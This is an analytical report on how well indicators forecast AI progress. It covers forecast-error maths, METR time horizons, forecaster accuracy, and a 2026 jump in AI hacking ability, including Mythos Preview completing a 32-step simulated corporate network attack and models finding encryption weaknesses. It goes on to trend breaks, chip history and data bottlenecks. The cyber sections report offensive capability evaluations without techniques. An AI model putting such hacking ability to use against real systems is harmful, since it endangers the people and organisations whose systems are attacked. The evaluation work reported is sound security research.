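J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond worked out how quickly such forecasts lose accuracy in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock. They tested the model on the cost histories of 53 technologies by forecasting each technology's later costs from a few earlier years and checking whether the errors were as large as the model implied.

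Suppose the shocks have variance K². An analyst has seen m past changes and forecasts τ steps ahead. The variance of the error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up with each step. The second comes from not knowing the true slope. Estimating the slope as the average of m past changes gives an error variance of K²/m, and extending the line by τ steps multiplies that by τ². The two terms are equal when τ = m, so a forecast that reaches as far ahead as the data go back has twice the error variance it would have if the slope were known exactly.

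In METR's January figures, for example, the longest 50% time horizons at the end of each quarter of 2025 were 60, 121, 214 and 320 minutes. The three quarterly changes were 1.01, 0.82 and 0.58 doublings, with an average of 0.81 and a standard deviation K of 0.22. Four more quarters at the average pace would add 3.2 doublings, for a forecast of about 50 hours at the end of 2026.

With τ = 4 and m = 3, the error variance is K² × (4 + 16/3), so the standard deviation is about 0.66 doublings. The usual 95% range is 20 to 122 hours, which is too narrow because three changes are hardly enough to estimate K. Allowing for this widens the range to about 7 to 360 hours, so a model could do anywhere from a day's work to two months' work unaided.

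A forecast three years ahead would be much worse. The bracket becomes 12 + 144/3 = 60, and four-fifths of that comes from uncertainty about the slope. With 12 past changes instead of three, the bracket would be 24. More years of data therefore greatly improve a long forecast, but only if the old data still describe the current trend, and METR's three doubling times give reason to doubt that.

The real range is wider for two further reasons. Farmer and Lafond found that fast years tended to follow fast years, so shocks accumulate more than in the simple formula. The formula also treats each past reading as exact, whereas METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours.

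### Effects outside the test

The AI Digest forecasters were least accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

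Forecasters overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. Some people who forecast much higher figures expected job losses and safety concerns to alarm the public that year.

The low forecast on biological and chemical weapons may matter most to security officials. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to devise new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also earn OpenAI's "high" rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, which forecasters didn't expect models to do.

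Cotra's predictions show a similar split between tests and practical work. By August, AI had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematics olympiad. In Cotra's view, it had also produced mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not the written paper. No AI agent had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra had given the journal paper and the wedding the same 20% chance.

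Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. An analyst could therefore forecast the ECI perfectly and still be wrong about when a model could replace an employee.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. That would explain the error on public opinion better than the one on revenue, which grew much faster than in the past. More data on effects would help, but effects also depend on different things than benchmark scores do. A benchmark score can rise as soon as a new model is released, while revenue depends on customers, prices and the supply of chips.

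### Long-range forecasts and government programmes

The longest forecasts can't yet be checked against outcomes, so analysts have to judge them indirectly. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047. Short-term accuracy doesn't help much in choosing which forecasters to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people forecast the first 38 questions and how much long-term danger they expected.

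Revisions to forecasts provide some evidence of their accuracy. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now, so a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't follow a predictable direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Dates from prediction markets and from forecasts based on computing power also moved earlier. This suggests that the older dates were too late, unless the forecasters were mostly following one another.

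Individual forecasters have also revised their forecasts in the other direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher lowered their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress that year hadn't been unusually fast. Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and later Opus 4.6 then exceeded expectations, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. A government plan based on the first revision would have needed to be reversed within months.

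Governments have paid for much of the research on forecasting. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the contest in the early 2010s that identified the first superforecasters. Its FUSE programme, from the same period, tried to spot emerging technologies by using software to analyse scientific papers and patents. In 2020, CSET launched Foretell, later renamed INFER, which put questions about technology and security to a crowd of forecasters. A good record of forecasting trade policy or patents is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting what the next frontier model can do.

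In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed the lack of resolved forecasts for checking calibration among the field's main weaknesses. If American agencies now make forecasts from their classified hacking tests, outsiders can't score them because there is no public record. The agencies could still keep a private record by writing down the result they expect before they test each new model.

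## Did the indicators warn of the 2026 jump in hacking ability?

Well before April 2026, public indicators showed that AI systems were quickly getting better at hacking. They did not show how soon a model would be able to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, which one did in April. In December, two AI companies announced that their models had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet, an ability that no public indicator tracked.

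### What was public before April

The most detailed public series came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. Its Frontier AI Trends Report, from December 2025, sorts hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need. Models completed 50% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks usually require more than ten years' experience. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The institute gave eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress could have been faster.

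Another result in the same report was more reassuring. The institute runs cyber ranges, practice networks where an attack takes many steps in sequence. On one range with nine stages, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two. A careful reader would have concluded that AI could help with parts of an attack but was some way from carrying out a whole one. Sarma and colleagues at RAND reached a similar conclusion in early 2026.

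Some expectations were already shifting. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* points out that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking largely as a hypothetical in 2025, while the 2026 edition described real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes Claude Opus 4.6 as a notable jump in hacking ability when it came out in February. Forecasters had also just underestimated progress on the Cybench hacking test, where the best score at the end of 2025 was about 20 points above the median forecast in the AI Digest survey.

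The most useful warning was not made public until May, when AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The paper disclosed that in February the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete from eight months to 4.7. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the old rate and 5.9-fold at the new one. If the institute had published the revision immediately, other governments and companies would have had about two months' notice that the trend had steepened.

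### The jump

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected companies under Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. The UK's AISI had already tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

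The institute then received a newer version of the model, which did even better. The table shows how many attempts out of ten reached the end of each range. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on a site with industrial equipment.

| Range | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, first version tested | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

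Glasswing companies had been using the newer version of Mythos since 7 April, so the institute's first results understated the hacking ability of the model already in use. Because the earlier version scored similarly to GPT-5.5, some commentators concluded that Mythos was nothing special.

Forecasts based on either of the institute's doubling times would have fallen well short of the result. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Doubling every eight months from there would give about 28 minutes by April 2026, and doubling every 4.7 months would give about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are not many to base an estimate on, few of them have human timings, and Sonnet 4.5 may already have been below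 the trend. Even so, these errors would have to be very large to explain the difference.

Those results also put Mythos Preview at the limit of what the institute's tests could measure. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and the institute had to cap the amount of text a model could process on each task because success rates were otherwise too high to calculate a time horizon.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best independent estimate of the size of the jump. It combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into a single index, using a version of the method behind the ECI. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. An official planning by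 that trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level of ability in about November 2026.

But Epoch AI compiled the index for this review in June, so nobody could have consulted it in March. Many of the benchmarks available in April were also close to saturation, which hid much of the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that harder tests later revealed.

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was better at finding flaws in the first place, and no unsaturated benchmark existed for this. It looked instead at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, which was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the rise, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. On curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos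 found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's practical advantage was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models, although being able to build larger models again was effectively a break in itself. This makes little difference to an official who had only the scores of released models, because those scores gave no sign that a larger model was coming.

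The bluntest official warning came in June, after the jump, when the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told leaders to prepare for AI-driven attacks. They said that "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Anthropic's restriction gave defenders some extra time, but not much. By September, OpenAI had said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. OpenAI planned a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

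### More recorded flaws, but how much more harm?

Researchers and companies record software flaws in a public catalogue, where each flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Only 442 of the 2026 entries credit Anthropic, so Mythos explains little of the rise unless many of its finds were not credited to the company.

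Forecasters repeatedly underestimated the surge. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, published a median forecast of 59,427 CVE entries for the year, with a 90% range from 30,012 to 117,673 (Infosecurity Magazine, *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*, 2026). By the middle of the year, it had raised its projection to about 66,000 (APNIC, *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*, 2026). In September, with more than 67,000 entries already published, experts were projecting 96,000, and the catalogue passed that total within two months.

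FIRST's wide forecast range was a better guide than its median. Computer Weekly reported that the 2025 total had only just reached the top of the previous forecast, and that FIRST had switched to a method that let the range extend further upwards than downwards. Even so, the catalogue has grown by roughly 530 entries a day since the end of August, and at that rate the total will pass the upper limit before the year ends.

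A count of recorded software flaws is an ambiguous sign of danger. It rises when models improve, but also when defenders spend more on searching, and software becomes safer when defenders find and repair flaws. Dontje (2026) points out in *There's only so much code* that Microsoft issued 1,415 advisories about flaws in October, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited one of those 1,415 flaws.

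The number of exploited flaws is a closer measure of actual harm. VulnCheck finds that a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%, are exploited. A doubling of the total therefore also doubles the number exploited, to roughly 1,400 instead of 670.

Other counts show a smaller increase. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from Cisco's security researchers showing that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds at an annual rate. All three sources show that attackers exploited more flaws than the year before, but their estimates of the increase range from about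 a third to a doubling.

The share of recorded flaws that are exploited is an unreliable statistic. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate it, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates the number of recorded flaws but not the number exploited. The share also looks too low when the number of recorded flaws is growing fast, because attackers have had less time to use the newest ones.

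In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, and one of its researchers said AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Google's researchers worry more about speed. After an AI agent found a serious flaw in a remote-access product, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week. A yearly total doesn't show that change in speed, which matters a great deal to a hospital that installs security updates once a month.

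These figures don't show that the tests exaggerated what Mythos could do. For most of the year, only vetted users, many of them defenders, had access to the strongest hacking models without safeguards. The counts come from a period when that restriction mostly held. The tests also measured attacks on undefended networks, and AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

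### The reported breach of classified systems

A claim by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would fill that gap if accurate. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, as the source.

The claim has been only partly confirmed. The Associated Press report *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes an anonymous US official, who said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run an authorised test through Project Glasswing and that Mythos had identified flaws in highly secure systems within hours. That did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

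The evidence supports the claim that Mythos quickly found flaws in sensitive systems during a test, but it doesn't support the words "broke into" or "almost all". Finding flaws is different from exploiting them, a distinction Epoch AI also drew. An analyst can't treat Warner's statement as a measurement without knowing how many systems the test covered and what access the model started with.

### Weaknesses in encryption

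On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so correcting a programming mistake can't repair them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

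The US government had made the discovery public three days earlier. The NSA called it "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a notice, while three agencies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if, for example, an adversary would have to rediscover the method and have a great deal of computing power to use it.

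No public indicator covered the ability to find new weaknesses in the mathematics behind a cipher. The benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index test whether a model can attack software and networks. The UK institute's Trends Report mentions cryptography only as something a model might bypass in a flawed program. Rising scores on mathematics tests were a general hint, but they did not show which kind of mathematics would be affected.

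Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, was the one specific public sign. It reported that Mythos Preview had helped researchers seriously weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. They were single findings with no earlier results to compare them with, so they showed that the ability existed but not how fast it was growing. Anyone who acted on them immediately would have gained about four months, but replacing encryption across a large organisation usually takes years.

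The companies may have had better information. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models' cryptographic abilities before release, but they don't publish the scores, and they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much warning the US government received.

Testers could build a public series, at least for simple cases, by giving each new model the same set of deliberately weakened ciphers and recording how many it breaks. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. An attack that only needs less computing than earlier ones is much harder to verify, and checking it often requires a human expert even when there is a computer-checked proof. A rising score on weakened ciphers would have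 given officials a reason to hurry the move to new standards, though they probably could not have used it to predict which of the ciphers in use would fail first.

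## Why can a steady trend break without warning?

A steady trend depends on conditions that the trend line doesn't show. Growth may be nearing a ceiling, or one slow step may be about to limit a process whose other steps keep getting faster. Trends can also break upwards when a model gets past the last obstacle in a long task, as hacking scores did in April 2026.

### Growth towards a ceiling

Epidemics and the sales of new products often grow exponentially at first, then level off as they run out of people to infect or customers to reach. The usual model for this S-shaped growth is the logistic curve. If today's level is 1 and the ceiling is L, the value after n doubling periods is

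y = L / (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−n))

An exponential from the same starting point reaches 2^n. With a ceiling 16 times today's level, the two compare as follows.

| Doubling periods from now | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 94% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 84% |
| 3 | 8 | 5.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 16 | 8.3 | 52% |
| 6 | 64 | 13.0 | 20% |

After two doubling periods, the gap between the logistic and exponential curves is only 16%, and errors in AI indicators are often larger than that. In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. After four doubling periods, the logistic curve is about half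 as high as the exponential, but an interval as wide as GPT-5's would still include both.

The growth rate also hardly changes at first. Over the first two periods, the logistic curve in the table grows by 1.75 doublings instead of 2, so its doubling time looks 14% longer. When METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, from 165 days to 131.

Better measurements don't always help forecasters predict when a trend will break. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that early data provide a lot of information about the growth rate of an S-shaped curve but very little about its ceiling. Some S-shaped curves are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so even perfect readings up to that point would fit any higher ceiling equally well. Forecasters who fit S-shaped curves to early data tend to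 put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, close to the present. For example, after M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production kept rising.

The same thing happened with AI. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found an inflection point in June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizons METR had measured around then were just under two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Soon after the paper was published, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimate, after it corrected a statistical mistake in March, was about 12 hours.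 Even the bottom of the very wide interval, 5.3 hours, was above the implied ceiling, although METR had changed some of its tasks in the meantime.

Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and didn't present their curves as a rigorous forecast. They also fitted a second model, which multiplies an AI system's basic ability by its reasoning skill and gives each its own S-shaped curve. This version tracked METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. In November, METR reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

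The idea behind the second model is still useful. Several S-shaped curves multiplied together can look like one steady exponential if each new technology takes off as the last one levels off. The trend continues only as long as breakthroughs keep arriving, and a chart of past results can't show whether the next one will. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engine to about 3,500 km/h. That record still stands because nobody has had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

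For people who don't understand what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it changes within the next *t* years is *t*/(*a* + *t*). Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives a 2/(7 + 2) = 22% chance of a change within two years. Dating it from the acceleration of 2024 gives about 50%. The rule is a reasonable check on anyone who is certain that progress is about to stop, but its estimate depends heavily on when the analyst thinks the trend began.

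### Slow steps that cap the total

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on programming and analysis and 10 on waiting for an experiment to run. Even if AI did all the programming and analysis instantly, the project would still take 10 days. Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

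| Share of the work that gets faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI already does 90% of the work 100 times faster, another tenfold improvement raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9. A benchmark that covered only the automated work would show a tenfold gain, but the whole project would run only 8% faster. If the AI instead stayed 100 times faster but did 99% of the work, the overall speed-up would rise from 9.2 to 50. An analyst who measures only how well AI does the tasks it already does could therefore overestimate the effect of the first change and miss the second.

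Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies and call the steps that hold back the rest "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation raises growth by giving more tasks to machines, but production still needs the tasks that only people can do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) summarises Jones and Tonetti's modest projections for AI as output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

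The size of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a plentiful input can replace a scarce one. Suppose machines make a share p of production, measured by cost, practically free, and the workers they replace move to the remaining tasks. In a simple version of the economists' model, with σ below 1, output can rise by at most a factor of

(1 / (1 − p))^(1 / (1 − σ))

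When p is 90% and there is no substitution (σ = 0), the maximum is tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. It rises to about 18-fold if σ is 0.2 and 100-fold if σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, there is no maximum.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones by the blogger Bayesian Investor, points out that the slow growth in Jones's model comes almost entirely from assuming an elasticity of 0.2. The pace of automation, about 2% of tasks a year, matters much less. The model also assumes a fixed set of tasks, whereas a company that is short of one input can often redesign its process to need less of it. Bayesian Investor traces much of the disagreement to different beliefs about how general-purpose AI will be. Jones's century of data, in which some tasks took very long to automate, is weak evidence about a machine that could do most intellectual work, because no machine of that period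 could.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner. Rapid growth requires improvement in nearly all the links, whereas an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system. Slow productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that AI isn't yet dangerous.

### Removing the last obstacle

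A task with many steps can go from nearly impossible to routine while each step improves gradually. If a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right, its chance of success is its reliability per step raised to the 20th power, assuming that errors are independent.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The jump can be even sharper if one step is much harder than the rest. A model that is 99% reliable at 19 steps but only 5% reliable at the remaining one will complete the 20-step task 4% of the time. If a new version becomes 99% reliable at that step too, and is no better at the other 19, its success rate rises to 82%.

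Researchers disagree about how many sudden jumps in AI ability come from the way they measure it. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Under their definition, which *Emergence* (2025) quotes, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, then do much better. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would fail to predict the improvement.

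Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might be a mirage, an argument that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. The probability a model assigns to each correct token may rise smoothly, but a long answer is correct only if every token is, so the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, like the success rates in the table.

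*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) supports this view with a test of 19 models. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10^25 training operations and then rose sharply. On one type of question, the researchers used results from the weaker models to predict how the strongest five would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, a simple division. Division is unlikely to be a newly emerged ability, so the researchers suggest that errors had built up over the earlier steps.

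Other researchers have kept the idea of emergence but now define it in terms of pretraining loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues' definition, in which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition allows for a small model trained well enough to match a larger one.

A security official has to care about the jump even if a smoother measure exists, because an attack either succeeds or fails. The smoother measure is useful as a warning. In the UK institute's 32-step network attack, a tester who recorded only complete attacks before April would have seen no successes, although Claude Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through on average. But the step count didn't show when the first complete attack would come, and testers can use such a measure only if they already know which steps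 matter.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Processor clock speeds rose for decades and then stalled in the mid-2000s, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs each second, so for a given design, programs run faster when the clock is faster.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when chip makers shrink a transistor and reduce its voltage in the same proportion. Let k be the factor by which its dimensions shrink, typically 1.4 per generation. A chip of the same size then holds k² times as many gates, the small circuits that do the logic. Each gate switches k times as fast and uses 1/k³ as much energy per switch. The chip's power consumption is the product of the three:

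k² × k × 1/k³ = 1

Each generation therefore had about twice as many gates, running 40% faster, and produced no more heat. If the voltage stops falling, however, the energy per switch falls only to 1/k of its previous level, and power becomes

k² × k × 1/k = k² ≈ 2

The heat then doubles with every generation.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains why the voltage stopped falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off. This leakage grows about tenfold each time designers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on, by a tenth of a volt. A problem that grows this way is easy to ignore until it is almost unmanageable. When thresholds were about 0.8 volts, the leakage was too small to matter. If it started at a millionth of the chip's power, halving the threshold would multiply it by about 10,000,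 but it would still be only 1% of the original power. Lowering the threshold by another two tenths of a volt would make the leakage as large as the chip's entire original power consumption.

Clock speeds had also been rising faster than Dennard's rule allowed, because designers were fitting less work into each cycle. A cycle lasted 60 to 90 gate delays (the time one gate takes to respond) at the end of the 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. Shortening the cycle made clocks several times faster, but it took a lot of power, and designers could not keep doing it. According to the National Research Council, Intel's Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as its older i486 but used 23 times as much power, after adjusting for differences in manufacturing technology. Chips were also getting close to 130 watts, the most that air cooling can handle.

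None of this was visible in the clock speeds. In November 2002, Intel introduced a 3.06 GHz Pentium 4, having doubled its clock speed within two years, according to the hardware site AnandTech. At that pace, processors would have reached about 170 GHz by mid-2014. Instead, The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) reports that Intel acknowledged in May 2004 that it had hit a "thermal wall". That October, Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) described reports that the company had dropped its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium.

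Semiconductor Engineering's *A decade at the ceiling* compares a Pentium 4 from 2004 with a Core i7 from 2014. The newer chip had about 1.4 billion transistors, 11 times as many as the older one, and was rated at 88 watts instead of 115. But its clock was only slightly faster, at 4.0 GHz.

Engineers had seen the problem coming. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage didn't shrink with the transistor, and in 2001 the industry's roadmap warned of a "Red Brick Wall" of unsolved problems that could arrive as early as 2003. Yet the roadmap kept projecting rapid growth in clock speeds until its 2007 edition, which cut the long-range rate from about 17% a year to 8%. Its figures were partly targets for manufacturers, but outsiders could easily mistake them for evidence. Ray Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* took all its values for 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap's 2002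 update, which means that much of its trend was projected.

An observer in 2002 would have learned most from the chips' power consumption and the number of gate delays per cycle, because both were approaching physical limits. The observer could have told from them that the trend had little room left, but not whether it would end. Chips had also run into a power problem in the 1980s, and the industry solved it by switching to a type of circuit that cut the power needed for a computation more than 30-fold. In 2002 it was reasonable to hope for another such solution.

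Clock speed was the most misleading indicator before the break, because it was still rising quickly when the limits were close. Transistor counts were afterwards a misleading guide to how fast an ordinary program would run. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only when software can divide its work among them. The work of training a neural network divides very well, so transistor counts remained a useful guide for AI long after clock speeds stalled.

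## Which bottlenecks could slow AI, and did past warnings of them come true?

Since 2022, researchers and journalists have warned that AI developers would run short of text, chips, electricity, money or productive ways to train their models. Chip components did run short, but global computing capacity kept growing quickly. Developers worked around limits on text and pretraining by changing how they trained their models. Most of the other warnings concern the years up to 2030 or later, so it is too early to judge them.

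### Text

Larger training runs need more text. Under a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model from 2022, a developer gets the best base model for a given amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per weight. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, for N weights and D tokens, so setting N to D/20 gives

C ≈ 0.3 × D²

Four times as much compute therefore calls for twice as much text, and people don't write new text nearly that fast.

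*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) first predicted that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. A later version forecast that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times the largest training set known at the time. That is enough for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 operations, which developers would reach in about five years if the compute used in the largest run kept growing fourfold a year.

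The date is very uncertain because the total amount of text could be from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion tokens. Compute rises with the square of the amount of text, so this 30-fold range becomes a 900-fold range in the compute of the largest possible run, or about five years of growth.

Developers don't seem to have hit this "data wall", partly because their training runs haven't grown as forecast. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, and under the Chinchilla rule even a run of 10^26 operations needs only about 18 trillion tokens. Real training sets are probably larger, since many companies train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

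Developers also make synthetic data, which is training material written by AI models. For example, a model writes many solutions to a programming problem, a computer runs them, and the developer keeps the ones that work. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that making a whole pretraining set from synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed to train a model. It reasoned that a model using ten times as much compute on each answer can write about as well as a model trained with ten times the compute. The smaller model can therefore produce suitable training text for the larger one, using about as much compute as the training itself. Nobody had shown that this worked for a frontier model, and a model trained too heavily on AI output may get worse, a problem known as model collapse.

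To tell whether training text is running short, an analyst would need to know what share of the available text the largest training set uses and how many times the model trains on it. Companies seldom publish either figure. From outside, a shortage might show up as pretraining loss falling more slowly than expected from the added compute. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026.

### Pretraining

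In November 2024, the press reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

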